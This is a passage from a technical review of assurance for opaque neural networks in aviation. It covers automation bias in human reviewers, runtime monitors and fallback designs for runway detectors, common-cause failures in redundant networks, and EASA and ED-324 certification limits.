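There is less evidence from aviation. In *Pilots and Pixels* (Ellenrieder, Ellenrieder et al., 2024), licensed pilots used a model's help to spot other aircraft in 222 recorded scenes from simulated flights, a task close to runway detection. The model's errors reduced the pilots' performance, and missed aircraft reduced it more than false alarms did. An explainable display lessened some of these effects but significantly increased the pilots' mental workload when the model raised a false alarm.

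*Explainable artificial intelligence in air traffic control* (Cartocci, Veyrié and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 experienced controllers and 10 students with a program that proposes course changes to keep aircraft apart. The program was a search algorithm, not a trained model. One display showed only the proposed solution, and the other added a heatmap of safe and unsafe course changes. The heatmap lowered workload, as measured from brain activity, and made participants more willing to use the tool. The experienced controllers still preferred the display without the heatmap, and participants thought the heatmap was more suitable for training and planning than for live traffic. The experiment measured workload and acceptance, so it doesn't show whether controllers would reject a bad proposal.

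Explanations may help so little partly because users can't check them. Sheh and Monteath (2018) point out in *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis* that an end user may be unable to distinguish the real basis of a decision from a plausible explanation made up afterwards.

Experience does not reliably protect users from following wrong suggestions either. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated about 80 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20 per cent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82 and 46 per cent. *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* reports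 a much smaller study of 10 clinicians who did see explanations, in which the more experienced clinicians followed the model more often.

### Simpler aids

A confidence score is easier to produce than an explanation and quicker to read. If the score is calibrated, about 90 per cent of the answers given with 90 per cent confidence are right. In the review tasks of Bansal and colleagues, seven of the model's eight mistakes were among the 25 of its 50 answers that it was least confident about, so a user who checked only that half could have caught those seven. The remaining mistake is more dangerous, because a high score encourages the user to accept it.

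A warning that conditions are outside the operational design domain requires even less of the user. EASA wants developers to tell users about unsafe operating conditions in time for them to respond, and to include the response in user training. If the procedure is to abandon the approach whenever the warning appears, the pilot doesn't have to judge the network. But the warning has to be reliable. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 57 studies, found that some clinicians dismissed alerts or lost trust after seeing a system fail, while others trusted too much.

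Users can also learn a system's limits in advance. In *Beyond Recommendations* (Zhang et al., 2024), 32 professional pilots chose diversion airports in a simulator. In one scenario the system favoured Hanover because it did not account for the heavy traffic there. Six of the eight pilots who received recommendations chose Hanover without considering traffic, compared with one of the eight who had no AI support. Four of eight made the same mistake when the system gave no recommendations but continuously highlighted possible problems at each airport, as did three of eight who had both kinds of support. With such small groups, only the difference between one and six was statistically significant.

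In interviews afterwards, 17 of the 32 pilots wanted to know what the system took into account, such as whether its fuel figure included the final reserve. Only three wondered why it had made a particular recommendation. A note on the display that the system ignores traffic would have addressed the error, but an accurate account of how it weighed fuel and weather would not.

*Trustworthy AI* (2025), a study of British air traffic controllers, supports this emphasis on limits. The controllers' existing tools are not always dependable, but the work is safe because controllers know when to rely on them and how to work around them. They learn this through daily use and from colleagues. When developers retrain a model, some of what its users have learned can suddenly be out of date.

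For the runway detector, the most useful aid may be the camera picture with the outline drawn over it. A pilot who sees the outline on a taxiway doesn't need the network's reasoning explained. In *AI in civil aviation*, the pilots' federation IFALPA asks for assistance that strengthens pilots' own perception and warns that over-reliance can lead them to neglect their senses. But a smeared lens that misleads the network may also mislead a pilot looking at the camera picture, so the view through the windscreen is better evidence.

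Designers can also ask people to decide before they see the model's answer. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) compares showing people the model's answer as advice with having a person and the model judge separately and a second person settle any disagreement. Separate judgment was more accurate overall, mainly because people given advice often refused to change their minds when the model was right. But people were better at rejecting the model's wrong answers when they saw them as advice. A hospital might reasonably choose separate judgment for its overall accuracy, but a safety case that relies on people to catch the model's errors would have to count missed errors separately.

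### When the safety case can rely on human correction

The important quantity is how often people miss the model's errors, which their accuracy on ordinary cases doesn't reveal:

P(error gets through) = P(model is wrong) × P(person misses it | model is wrong)

Suppose a model gives a wrong mammogram rating once in 1,000 cases and very experienced radiologists review its ratings. If they were as accurate with wrong suggestions as with correct ones (82 per cent), an error would get through in about one case in 5,600. At the 46 per cent accuracy that Dratsch and colleagues measured with wrong suggestions, an error would get through in about one case in 1,800. People and models also tend to find the same cases hard. In *Beyond AI advice*, people judging independently often made the same choice as the model when it was wrong.

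Developers therefore need trials in which the model makes the kinds of mistakes it is likely to make in service. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis*, a medical review, recommends recording the person's first decision, the model's output and the final decision, along with time and workload. Developers can then count how often people abandon a correct answer after seeing the model's output, and how often they correct the model. The review also recommends separate results for users with different levels of experience. To show with 95 per cent confidence that pilots miss fewer than one error in ten, testers would need the pilots to catch all of 29 independent errors. To show that they miss fewer than one in a hundred, the pilots would have to catch all of 299.

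Even these trials may overestimate how many errors pilots catch. Someone who sees several errors in an afternoon expects more, whereas a detector that fails once in 10,000 approaches may work for years before its first mistake. *MDEF-AI*, a framework for evaluating clinical AI, lists high system accuracy among the main causes of automation bias, along with time pressure and eye-catching displays. Trials should therefore include long runs of correct outputs, with errors that participants don't expect. If the display includes an explanation, another group should do the same trials without it, because the explanation may make pilots miss more errors.

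A safety case can claim credit for human correction if the person has evidence of the error that doesn't come from the model, has time to act on it, and has caught such errors often enough in realistic trials. In aviation, the trials would support the judgement about how severe a failure is, not a numerical estimate of crew error. An explanation is required if people in the trials catch enough errors with it but too few without it. For the runway display, a pilot in clear daylight could plausibly meet these conditions without an explanation, but a pilot in thick cloud who has only the detector's guidance could not meet them even with a perfect explanation.

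## Can monitors and backup systems make an opaque model acceptable?

Another machine can sometimes catch a network's errors when a pilot cannot. In the usual design, the opaque model controls the aircraft only while a runtime monitor, a simpler and conventionally developed component, detects that the aircraft is within safe limits. When the aircraft breaches a limit, a switch gives control to a fallback. In the safety case, engineers then have to prove a great deal about the monitor, the switch and the fallback, and much less about the model.

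### The Simplex design

Engineers call this arrangement the Simplex architecture. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), its inventors wanted a safe way to try out new controllers on critical equipment and to update them while the equipment was running. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes the parts. For a neural network that flies an approach, they would work together like this:

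1. The network reads the camera image and proposes a steering command.
2. The fallback continuously calculates a safe command of its own, such as levelling the wings and climbing.
3. The monitor compares the aircraft's height, speed and position, taken from trusted instruments, with fixed limits.
4. The switch passes on the network's command if everything is within limits, and otherwise the fallback's.

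ASTM F3269, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), makes the design an industry standard. It was written with unmanned aircraft in mind, but parts of it are expected to suit crewed aircraft too. It adds an "input manager", which checks incoming data so that a bad reading can't corrupt the monitor.

In *ASTM F3269*, Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues explain the reasoning behind a late draft of the standard. The monitor, switch and fallback must all have the assurance level that the network's job would otherwise require, so if wrong steering could be catastrophic, all three need level A. The fallback may fly less well than the network, but it must keep the aircraft safe wherever the network is allowed to operate. The requirement for readable, traceable software then applies to these three parts, which can meet it, instead of the network. Developers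 can also retrain the network after approval with fewer changes to the paperwork, because the approval doesn't depend on the network's parameters.

*Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (Morikawa and Matsubara, 2020) divides the burden in the same way under IEC 61508. If the monitor is sufficiently independent, the learned component no longer counts as safety-related, and the monitor takes on the component's SIL. The UK Military Aviation Authority likewise advises reducing a learned component's criticality by design. EASA provides for "safety risk mitigation" around a model but does not allow lower assurance levels inside the AI component.

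### What a monitor can check

Some monitors check inputs before the model uses them. One kind uses instruments other than the camera to check whether the aircraft is inside the operational design domain. Another checks whether the image itself is unlike the training images, which is called out-of-distribution detection. Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues (2024), in *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II*, consider such a check essential for any guarantee about performance on new data. Test results and generalisation bounds both assume that inputs in service resemble those used in development, and an input monitor can warn when they don't. But a network may handle an unusual image correctly, and it may also fail on an image similar to those it was trained on.

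Other monitors rely on the model's own confidence, or on whether its internal activations resemble those from cases it got right. But a network can be confident and badly wrong, particularly on images unlike its training data.

An output monitor checks the answer or its consequences. It might reject a runway position that jumps 200 metres between consecutive images, or a command that would take the aircraft below its approach path.

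### Detection and false alarms on runway images

In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) measured how well several monitors protect a small runway detector. They tested the detector on 2,212 synthetic images of 79 runways that it had not seen in training. It was wrong on 20.2 per cent of the images by their strict standard, which required its box to overlap the true one by at least 70 per cent.

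The first monitor checked the aircraft's position and attitude against the intended approach. The second compared four simple properties of each image, such as brightness and the amount of edges, with those of the training images. The third checked numbers computed near the network's output against the ranges seen for correct detections. The table gives their results as shares of the detector's wrong and right answers.

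| Monitor | Wrong answers caught | Right answers rejected | Error rate among accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 20.2% |
| Position and attitude | 23% | 20% | 19.6% |
| Image appearance | 20% | 19% | 19.9% |
| Network's internal numbers | 20% | 8% | 18.1% |
| All three | 48% | 39% | 17.7% |

Together the monitors caught nearly half the errors, but they also rejected so many good images that the detector was wrong on the accepted ones almost as often as before, as the last column shows. Dario and colleagues conclude that monitors like these leave the detector available too little of the time for safety-critical use. They deliberately chose simple techniques, so better monitors are surely possible.

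The team then degraded the images. With heavy noise, the detector was wrong 82 per cent of the time, and the appearance monitor rejected every image, which is a sensible response to a broken camera. The monitor of internal numbers caught only 6 per cent of the errors, down from 20 per cent on clean images, because the noise that misled the detector also disturbed the numbers the monitor depended on. But the appearance monitor caught only 16 per cent of the errors caused by a moderate blur like that of frosted glass.

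### Checking an answer against geometry

An output monitor can work much better if correct answers must obey a known rule. *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (Valentin, Katz and colleagues, 2025) adapts a check that satellite-navigation receivers use to find faulty signals. The paper's network estimates the positions of the runway's four corners in the image and the uncertainty of each estimate.

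A conventional program then finds the aircraft position and orientation that best fit those corners, and calculates where the corners should appear from there. The corners provide eight coordinates, two more than the six needed to determine position and orientation, so the program can check whether they are consistent. If the mismatch between the calculated corners and the network's corners is large compared with the network's uncertainty estimate, the program rejects the network's answer.

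To test the check, the team altered the network's answers by moving the far end of the runway 184 metres from its true position. The check clearly distinguished the altered answers from the normal ones, and it didn't require anyone to know how the network found the corners. However, the check fails when all the corners are wrong in a consistent way, because they then fit some other aircraft position perfectly. For example, it would not catch a network that outlined a parallel runway of the same size.

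### What a monitor is worth per landing

Suppose a detector makes a hazardous error once in 1,000 landings, and a monitor misses one error in 100. If the monitor is no more likely to miss the detector's real errors than any others, the probability that an error gets through is

10⁻³ × 10⁻² = 10⁻⁵

per landing. That is a hundredfold improvement, and it matches the usual limit for a major failure.

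Now suppose that a tenth of the detector's errors have a cause that also blinds the monitor, such as low sun shining into a camera that both of them use. The monitor misses all of those errors and one in 100 of the rest:

10⁻³ × (0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.01) = 1.09 × 10⁻⁴

The risk is eleven times higher than the first calculation suggested. Nine in ten of the errors still have nothing to do with the shared cause, but they now contribute less than a tenth of the risk. Improving the monitor hardly helps:

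| Share of errors with a cause that blinds the monitor | Risk per landing if the monitor misses 1 in 100 of the others | Risk per landing if it misses 1 in 1,000 of the others |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 1% | 2.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 10% | 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 50% | 5.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 5.0 × 10⁻⁴ |

Independence also makes the testing practical. About 3,000 landings without a hazardous error would support the figure for the detector, and about 300 staged errors, all caught, would support the figure for the monitor. Testing the pair together to 10⁻⁵ would take 300,000 landings. Developers can skip the other 297,000 only if they can show that the detector's real errors are no harder to catch than the staged ones. Neither short test can show this, since a shared cause might never appear in either.

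Engineers also cannot solve this problem by waiting for real errors and counting how many the monitor catches. At one error per 1,000 landings, they would need 300,000 landings to collect 300 errors.

If a failure would be catastrophic, the same detector would have to be brought down to 10⁻⁹, so the monitor could miss only one error in a million across all causes combined.

### Why copies fail together

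Adding more networks has the same difficulty. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (2021) points out that failure probabilities multiply only if the failures are independent, which they may not be. Three networks that each failed in one landing in 1,000 would all fail together once in a billion landings if their failures were independent, but more often if they tended to fail on the same landings. Identical copies are the worst case. In nuclear control systems, according to *GURU* (2026), the main worry about simultaneous failures is software faults that every copy shares, and the established defence is to use different designs.

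Using different designs for redundant components helps, but less than one might hope. *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (2020) reports that supposedly diverse components tended to fail together in experiments sponsored by NASA, the nuclear industry and others. Morikawa and Matsubara suggest giving redundant networks different kinds of input, or having separate teams build them with different models and training data. Even so, two teams that collect training images in good weather may both produce networks that fail in haze.

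Paul, Prince and colleagues (2026) work through a hypothetical example in *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System*, a research report that the FAA published in July. After touchdown, three networks, each connected to its own camera, estimate how far the aircraft is from the runway's centre line and which way it is pointing. Each network has a filter that removes unusual images. If all three outputs disagree for ten cycles in a row, the flight computer announces a failure.

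Three cameras protect well against a cracked lens on one of them, but darkness affects all three at once. On test images from one simulated runway, the network's average squared error was four to six times as high at night as in the other conditions. If the three networks were copies, they could make similar mistakes in the dark, and an alarm that depends on disagreement between them would then not go off.

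To support a claim of independence, engineers therefore have to look for shared causes of failure one by one. In a set of safety-case templates for Britain's defence laboratory Dstl, Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) recommend listing "defeaters", or reasons a claim might be false, and answering each in the argument. For a runway detector and its monitor, the list might include a common lens, power supply, navigation database or set of training images. A monitor that uses radio signals instead of the camera removes several of these at once.

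### Where the design works

At every point where the network may operate, F3269 requires a monitor that can detect its misbehaviour and a fallback that can keep the aircraft safe. In practice, engineers need a simple definition of what counts as unsafe, a way to detect it in time, and a safe action to take next.

A flight-path limiter can meet all of these conditions. It checks whether the aircraft is below the floor of the approach corridor by comparing two heights, which instruments independent of the network can measure. Simple mechanics determines how early the monitor must act. Suppose a network doubles an aircraft's normal rate of descent to 20 feet per second. The monitor and switch take one second to react, and the fallback takes another three to stop the descent. The aircraft loses 20 feet in the first second and about 30 during the recovery, so the monitor has to act at least 50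 feet above the true limit, plus an allowance for errors in the height measurement.

The same calculation shows that the limiter stops working in the last 50 feet before touchdown, because the fallback has no room to recover. Nagarajan and colleagues say that designers must either close such a gap with another monitor or fallback, or forbid the network to operate there.

Separation between aircraft is another limit that engineers can state simply. In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) proved that runtime checks prevent collisions in groups of F-16s flown by neural networks, even though the networks occasionally issue unsafe commands. The checks use no information about the networks' internals, and they remove the need to verify the fallback controller in advance.

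Sometimes a crude fallback is enough. Nagarajan and colleagues describe a German study of unmanned cargo aircraft in which a monitor checks that the aircraft stays within a permitted area over unpopulated land. If the aircraft leaves that area, the system ends the flight. This is acceptable only because nobody is on board and hardly anyone is below.

The runway-alignment example has no such safe fallback. Paul and colleagues rate losing steering guidance after touchdown as catastrophic, just like wrong guidance. If the filters rejected every image, they would replace one catastrophic failure with another. A monitor that can only reject answers reduces the danger if having no answer is safer than having a wrong one.

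### Where checking is as hard as the task

In obstacle perception, the hard part is detecting the danger. The rule "don't hit anything" is easy to write, but to tell whether a detector had overlooked a person on the runway, a monitor would have to find the person itself. If a simple program could do that reliably, the designers would not have needed a network. Dario and colleagues likewise say that computer vision in general often has no straightforward alternative to a neural network. Paul and colleagues add that when a network processes a normal but unfamiliar image, it is usually impossible to tell during operation whether the output is right without another source of information.

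Designers can sometimes have the monitor check for less. A radar might detect anything large and solid ahead without identifying it, which would cover a parked lorry but perhaps not a child. In *Synergistic Simplex*, Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026) call the limited performance of such monitors a major bottleneck. They propose letting the monitor use the network's outputs, which runtime-assurance designs normally prohibit because a wrong output could mislead the monitor too. They derived conditions under which this improves performance without weakening the safety guarantee, so the prohibition may be stricter than necessary. The guarantee still covers only the hazards that the monitor could handle on its own.

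ASTM concedes that its architecture will not suit every use. The aerospace research group AVSI has asked whether Simplex monitors can work for very complex learned systems, and when they cannot.

The FAA has not settled this question either. Its report *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), published in June, assessed runtime assurance and contingency management, among other ways to reduce the risk of learned components. It finds great potential in these components but says that assurance methods and certification need significant advances before aircraft can rely on them safely. It calls for better ways to manage models' uncertainty, AI-specific standards, and more research on real-time monitoring and on how people work with these systems. The project ended in September 2024, but the false-alarm rates that Dario and colleagues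 have measured since then suggest that monitoring still needs that research.

A perception monitor is usually one piece of evidence among several. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) treats runtime protection as a complement to testing and formal verification, because none of them is enough alone. Testing can reveal which failures a monitor should detect, and verification can supply limits for the monitor to enforce.

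### The cost of needless switching

Every false alarm takes control away from a model that was working. If the monitor in the earlier calculation also raised a false alarm on one landing in 100, it would cause about ten unnecessary go-arounds for every real error it caught. An airline with 400 flights a week, like Xwing's, would make four unnecessary ones a week.

A go-around uses fuel, takes time and carries some risk. If one needless go-around in 1,000 went dangerously wrong, false alarms would add 10⁻⁵ to the risk per landing, which equals the total risk that was supposed to remain with the monitor in place. Frequent false alarms also lead crews to distrust the warning. The safety case must therefore include the risk from switching as well as the risk from failing to switch.

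Designers can make a monitor less prone to false alarms, but it then takes longer to give a genuine warning. The ten-cycle rule in the runway-alignment example prevents one odd image from raising the alarm. At 30 images a second, the rule delays a genuine warning by a third of a second. At one image a second, the rate at which researchers recorded the training data, the delay is ten seconds, during which an aircraft rolling at 60 knots would cover about 300 metres. Handing control back needs similar care, because if the monitor does so as soon as the aircraft is barely inside the limits, the system may switch back and forth between two controllers that are steering in different directions.

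## What do aviation regulators accept today?

Aviation regulators will approve some opaque models, but so far only for functions whose failure would be classed as major at worst. EASA considers learned components on aircraft up to design assurance level C, and the FAA has agreed on a way to approve one small neural network at level D. Neither agency has finished binding rules for machine learning, so each settles the details with the applicant, project by project.

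### EASA's four blocks

EASA sets out its expectations in a concept paper, whose second issue came out in March 2024. The paper isn't law, but EASA already applies it to certification projects through special conditions, which are extra requirements for features that the existing rules don't cover. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by three engineers from Leonardo, Airbus and Collins Aerospace (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer), reports that several manufacturers and suppliers had applied on this basis and that the first formal approvals were due by the end of 2025.

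EASA sorts its roughly 130 objectives into four blocks. The first, trustworthiness analysis, applies in full to every application. Developers describe what the system is for and who will use it, then assess its safety, security and ethical effects, including the risk that users will rely on it too much or lose their skills. As part of this analysis, developers of the runway detector would work out whether a misplaced outline is a minor failure or a hazardous one.

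The depth of the other three blocks depends on the application. AI assurance covers learning assurance, explanations for engineers and investigators, and in-flight data recording. Human factors covers explanations for the pilot or controller, the division of work between person and machine, and error handling. Safety risk mitigation addresses any risk that remains after the other blocks are applied.

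### How learning assurance works

Engineers often draw ordinary aviation development as a V. Requirements become more detailed down the left side, and tests check each level of requirements up the right. EASA uses a W for learned components because developers in effect build them twice, first as a trained model on powerful computers and then as software or hardware for the aircraft.

For the runway detector, the work would go roughly like this:

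1. Developers write down what the detector must achieve and define its operational design domain.
2. They set quality requirements for the images, collect images that cover the domain, and divide them into separate sets for training, for choices made during training, and for the final test.
3. Before training, they choose a type of model and decide how much error and instability they can accept.
4. They train the model and test it on the images they held back.
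5. They convert it to run on the aircraft's computer, then repeat the tests of performance, stability and robustness on the converted version.

An assessor can follow this trail from the requirements through the data to the tests. It replaces some of the links between requirements and code that a network lacks, but it doesn't extend to individual parameters. EASA asks developers to record how explainable a type of model is when they choose it, but doesn't forbid deep networks.

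### When the box stays closed

EASA accepts that developers "may not always be able to open the 'AI black box'" far enough to meet every objective. After planning all the other work, developers must judge whether the gaps in explainability and learning assurance leave too much risk. If so, they must add protection around the model.

A system will probably need more protection if it is more critical or has more authority, and experience in service also matters. EASA suggests a monitor that can shut down the learned function and hand over to a conventional backup, the kind of design examined in the previous section. Another option is to let the crew switch the function off if its mistakes distract them. EASA also mentions licensing AI agents in the longer term, much as pilots are licensed.

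This protection can make up only for gaps in explainability and learning assurance, so a better monitor can't compensate for the lack of a proper hazard assessment. EASA gives no formula for how much protection a given gap requires. The protection should be in proportion to the remaining risk and to what remains unknown, so the applicant and EASA have to agree on what is enough.

### Two scales for one system

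EASA adjusts its objectives according to the assurance level and an AI level, which reflects how much authority the system has.

| AI level | Who decides and acts | Example on an approach |
|---|---|---|
| 1A | The person does both; the system adds to what the person perceives | An outline of the runway on a display |
| 1B | The person does both; the system helps with the choice | A display that recommends a go-around |
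| 2A | The system can act to help the person reach a goal; the person can override it | The system steers along an approach the pilot has chosen |
| 2B | The person and the system share a goal and divide the work, and the person can still override | The system and the pilot work out a diversion together |
| 3A | The system decides and acts; a person monitors remotely | A cargo drone lands itself under remote watch |
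| 3B | The system decides and acts without a person | A cargo drone lands itself with nobody watching |

Issue 02 covers levels 1A to 2B. EASA stresses that the two scales are largely independent. The outline on the display has the least authority of any example in the table, but it could be safety-critical if a pilot in cloud depended on it.

Each objective applies either to all four levels from 1A to 2B, or only from 1B, 2A or 2B upwards. Under one objective, for example, a system should be able to propose alternative solutions and support its position. That makes sense for a system that plans a diversion with the pilot, but not for one that outlines a runway, because it has no position to support.

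### The objectives compared

EASA's table of objectives has five columns, from AL 1, the strictest, to AL 5. For aircraft equipment, levels A, B, C and D correspond to AL 1, 2, 3 and 5. Ground-based air traffic systems use a separate scale, the software assurance level (SWAL), whose four levels correspond to AL 1, 3, 4 and 5.

Each column of EASA's table marks an objective as either expected or left to the applicant's discretion. Some expected objectives also require independence, meaning someone other than the developer does the checking. The table's layout suggests the following pattern for the two aircraft levels EASA currently accepts.

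| Objective | What the developer has to do | Level C | Level D |
|---|---|---|---|
| LM-04 | Give quantified generalisation bounds | Expected | Discretionary |
| LM-14 | Check those bounds on the test data | Expected | Discretionary |
| LM-11 | Analyse the stability of the training algorithm | Expected | Discretionary |
| LM-12 | Verify the trained model's stability across the whole domain | Expected | Expected |
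| LM-13 | Verify the trained model's robustness in adverse conditions | Expected | Expected |
| EXP-01 to EXP-03 | Identify who besides the end user needs explanations, what they need and how to provide it | Expected | Discretionary |
| EXP-04 to EXP-07 | Indicate confidence, and monitor inputs, outputs and confidence | Expected | Discretionary |
| EXP-09 | Record the data needed to explain the system's behaviour afterwards | Expected | Expected |
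| EXP-10 | Decide how much explanation the end user needs for each output | Expected | Expected |
| SRM-01 | Decide whether the system needs extra protection | Expected | Discretionary |

If this reading is right, developers must test robustness at either level but need a generalisation bound only at level C. The detector's team would therefore test it on images with glare and dirt even for a simple advisory display. For level C, they would also have to state how much worse it might perform across its whole domain than on its development images.

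LM-04 doesn't specify how tight the bound must be, and the simplest bounds for large networks are too loose to be informative. Bezzecchi and colleagues expect applicants to combine theoretical analysis with extensive tests on varied and difficult data. EASA has also funded research into practical ways to meet the objective, through a project called MLEAP. For now, the evidence for LM-04 will probably consist mostly of careful statistical testing, with some theory to support it.

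Regulators appear to start expecting explanations for engineers and assessors at level C, but the question of what the pilot needs also arises at level D. This is consistent with the lighter review that ordinary software gets at level D. The pilot may be the main safeguard at that level, so what the pilot can understand still matters.

EASA classes objectives EXP-04 to EXP-07 as explainability, but a developer could meet all four without learning anything about how the network finds a runway. They require a confidence score and monitors that detect when inputs or outputs leave their specified limits. The first three explainability objectives do concern understanding, but they are based on people's needs and set no minimum for how well the network must be understood.

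EASA calls explainability a key property of any safety-related AI system, so a level C applicant still can't declare that nobody needs an explanation. The applicant has to show what engineers, certification staff and accident investigators need to know and how they will find it out. A tested explanation method or good flight records might meet part of that need.

### Where EASA draws the line

The table has columns for the strictest assurance levels, but EASA doesn't yet accept learned components at those levels. For supervised learning, EASA initially excludes any component that contains items at DAL A or B, SWAL 1 or 2, or AL 1, 2 or 3.

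This seems contradictory because the table puts AL 3 in the same column as DAL C, which EASA does accept. The wording would make sense if the DAL limit applies to aircraft and the other two apply to ground systems, since AL is also the name of a scale in the standard for ground software. On that reading, a network on an aircraft can go up to level C, while one in an air traffic control centre can be no more demanding than SWAL 3 or AL 4.

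EASA has less confidence in unsupervised learning, in which an algorithm looks for patterns in unlabelled data. It accepts components trained this way only at DAL D, SWAL 4 or AL 5, partly because methods for bounding their generalisation are even less mature.

The agency says it set this limit because it has little experience with its own guidance and because there are no accepted methods yet for meeting some of the hardest objectives. Opacity contributes to the second problem, but the limit doesn't depend on it. A readable decision tree that an algorithm learned from data is as ineligible for level B as a deep network. Choosing an interpretable model therefore doesn't exempt an applicant from the limit, though it should make many of the objectives easier to meet.

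The ceiling for aircraft also falls close to the point where testing alone stops being practical, though EASA doesn't give this as its reason.

EASA also forbids assurance level reduction inside an "AI/ML constituent", the package that holds a model along with the conventional software that prepares its inputs and processes its outputs. In an ordinary aircraft system, designers can sometimes develop two independent items at lower assurance levels if both would have to fail before anything dangerous happened. But if a runway-finding package needed level B, its designers couldn't put two separately trained networks inside and develop each to level C.

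It is less clear whether a backup outside the package can lower the network's level. EASA's sentence mentions only items within the package, but Bezzecchi and colleagues read the restriction more broadly, to mean that developers can't assume a lower criticality for a learned element just because it is part of a larger system. If the restriction applies only within the package, a designer could still argue that an independent radio receiver justifies level C for a network whose job would otherwise need level B. If the broader reading is right, the receiver would make the aircraft safer but might not make the network eligible. An applicant would need to settle this with EASA before choosing a design, because the main attraction of the Simplex architecture is that it moves the burden of assurance away from the model.

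### Proposals since late 2025

EASA is now turning the concept papers into regulation. In November 2025 it published a first proposal, NPA 2025-07, with detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. According to EASA, the proposal responds to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems and should later provide a framework for other parts of aviation. EASA expects the wider rulemaking task to affect regulations on aircrew, air traffic management, drones and aerodromes, among others.

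EASA's first proposal sets general standards for AI assurance, human factors and ethics in systems that assist people or work with them. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that public comments closed in March and that, as of September, EASA had not yet published its responses. EASA had also not yet issued a second proposal, which will apply the general standards to particular areas of aviation.

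EASA published a third issue of the concept paper on 3 June 2026, also as a proposal. EASA (2026) extended the guidance to level 3 automation, reinforcement learning (in which a model learns by trial and error) and symbolic AI (which reasons from explicit facts and rules). Comments were due by 12 August, and in early December EASA still listed the document as a proposal, so Issue 02 remains the latest finished version.

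In a paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) states that the level of explanation should suit the safety and operational context. It ties the amount of assurance to the safety risk and to how much people rely on the system.

That second test could make it easier to use opaque models in supporting roles. Suppose a maintenance company uses a network to look for cracks in X-ray images. If an inspector independently examines every image, the company may not need to qualify the network as a tool. If the same network clears images that nobody else will examine, the company must qualify it to a level that matches the risk.

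The blog post *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026) summarises the opening chapters of the proposed third issue. According to the post, EASA keeps the distinction between explanations for engineers and explanations for users, and it acknowledges that nobody can exhaustively verify a learning system. EASA describes the operational design domain as a "proxy" for traceability. An engineer can show that an output occurred within conditions the system was designed to handle, instead of tracing the output to a rule.

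The proxy is useful but weaker than tracing each line of code to a requirement, which gives the line a stated purpose. The network should work on any image that falls within the design domain, but it may still get the image wrong.

The most important change that *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* describes is a proposal to count a system's safety benefits when assessing its criticality. Safety assessments have traditionally looked at what happens when equipment fails and given no credit for accidents it prevents. Under the proposal, an applicant who demonstrates a net safety benefit could receive a reduction of one assurance level. An EASA board would decide each case. The reduction would never apply to the most catastrophic failures or take a system below a set minimum.

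If EASA adopts this and keeps its present ceiling, a learned function that would otherwise need level B might become eligible at level C. For example, a runway detector that warns pilots who are about to land on a taxiway might prevent more accidents than it causes, but the present rules give it no credit for that. The benefit would be hard to demonstrate because landings on taxiways are rare. An applicant would need a lot of data to show that the detector reduces them and that its own errors don't introduce a worse danger. The blog post mentions "shadow operations", in which a system runs during real flights to gather data. These trials could show how often the detector would have raised the alarm, but not how crews would have responded.

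### A joint standard that is still a draft

American and European approvals usually rest on shared industry standards. The software standard, DO-178C, has a European version with the same content, and both agencies accept it. Since 2019, a joint committee of the American standards body SAE International and its European counterpart EUROCAE has been working on an equivalent for machine learning, called ARP6983 in America and ED-324 in Europe.

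The committee addresses opacity with a development process much like EASA's, which is also W-shaped and uses learning assurance. According to SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to the FAA on the seventh draft, the severity of a failure determines which objectives developers must meet and what evidence they must produce.

The draft's limits are close to EASA's, but they differ for ground systems and for unsupervised learning.

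| Type of system | EASA's Issue 02 | ED-324, 2025 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised learning on aircraft | Up to DAL C | Up to DAL C |
| Supervised learning in air traffic systems | Up to SWAL 3 or AL 4 | Up to SWAL 2 or AL 3 |
| Unsupervised learning | Only DAL D, SWAL 4 or AL 5 | Not covered |
| Reinforcement learning | Left for a later issue | Left for a later issue |

A SWAL 2 air traffic tool could therefore meet the draft standard in full and still be unacceptable to EASA under Issue 02. The draft covers only models that finish learning before they enter service. It also leaves out human factors, so a developer couldn't use it to decide what to explain to a pilot.

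The committee treats a finished model as software that is either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified. It can do so because it defines safety by performance thresholds and acceptable error, so a detector that misplaces one runway in 10,000 is "correct" if its requirements allow that many errors. The hard part is then showing that the model meets the threshold and that the aircraft can tolerate the remaining errors. Neither requires explaining the model's reasoning, but both depend on test data that represent real use.

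Publication has slipped. The first SAE ballot ended in April 2025 with about 1,800 comments, and the committee then aimed to publish in June 2026. EUROCAE's working group page, *WG-114*, has since listed ED-324 as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026. A separate report on human factors has the same target date.

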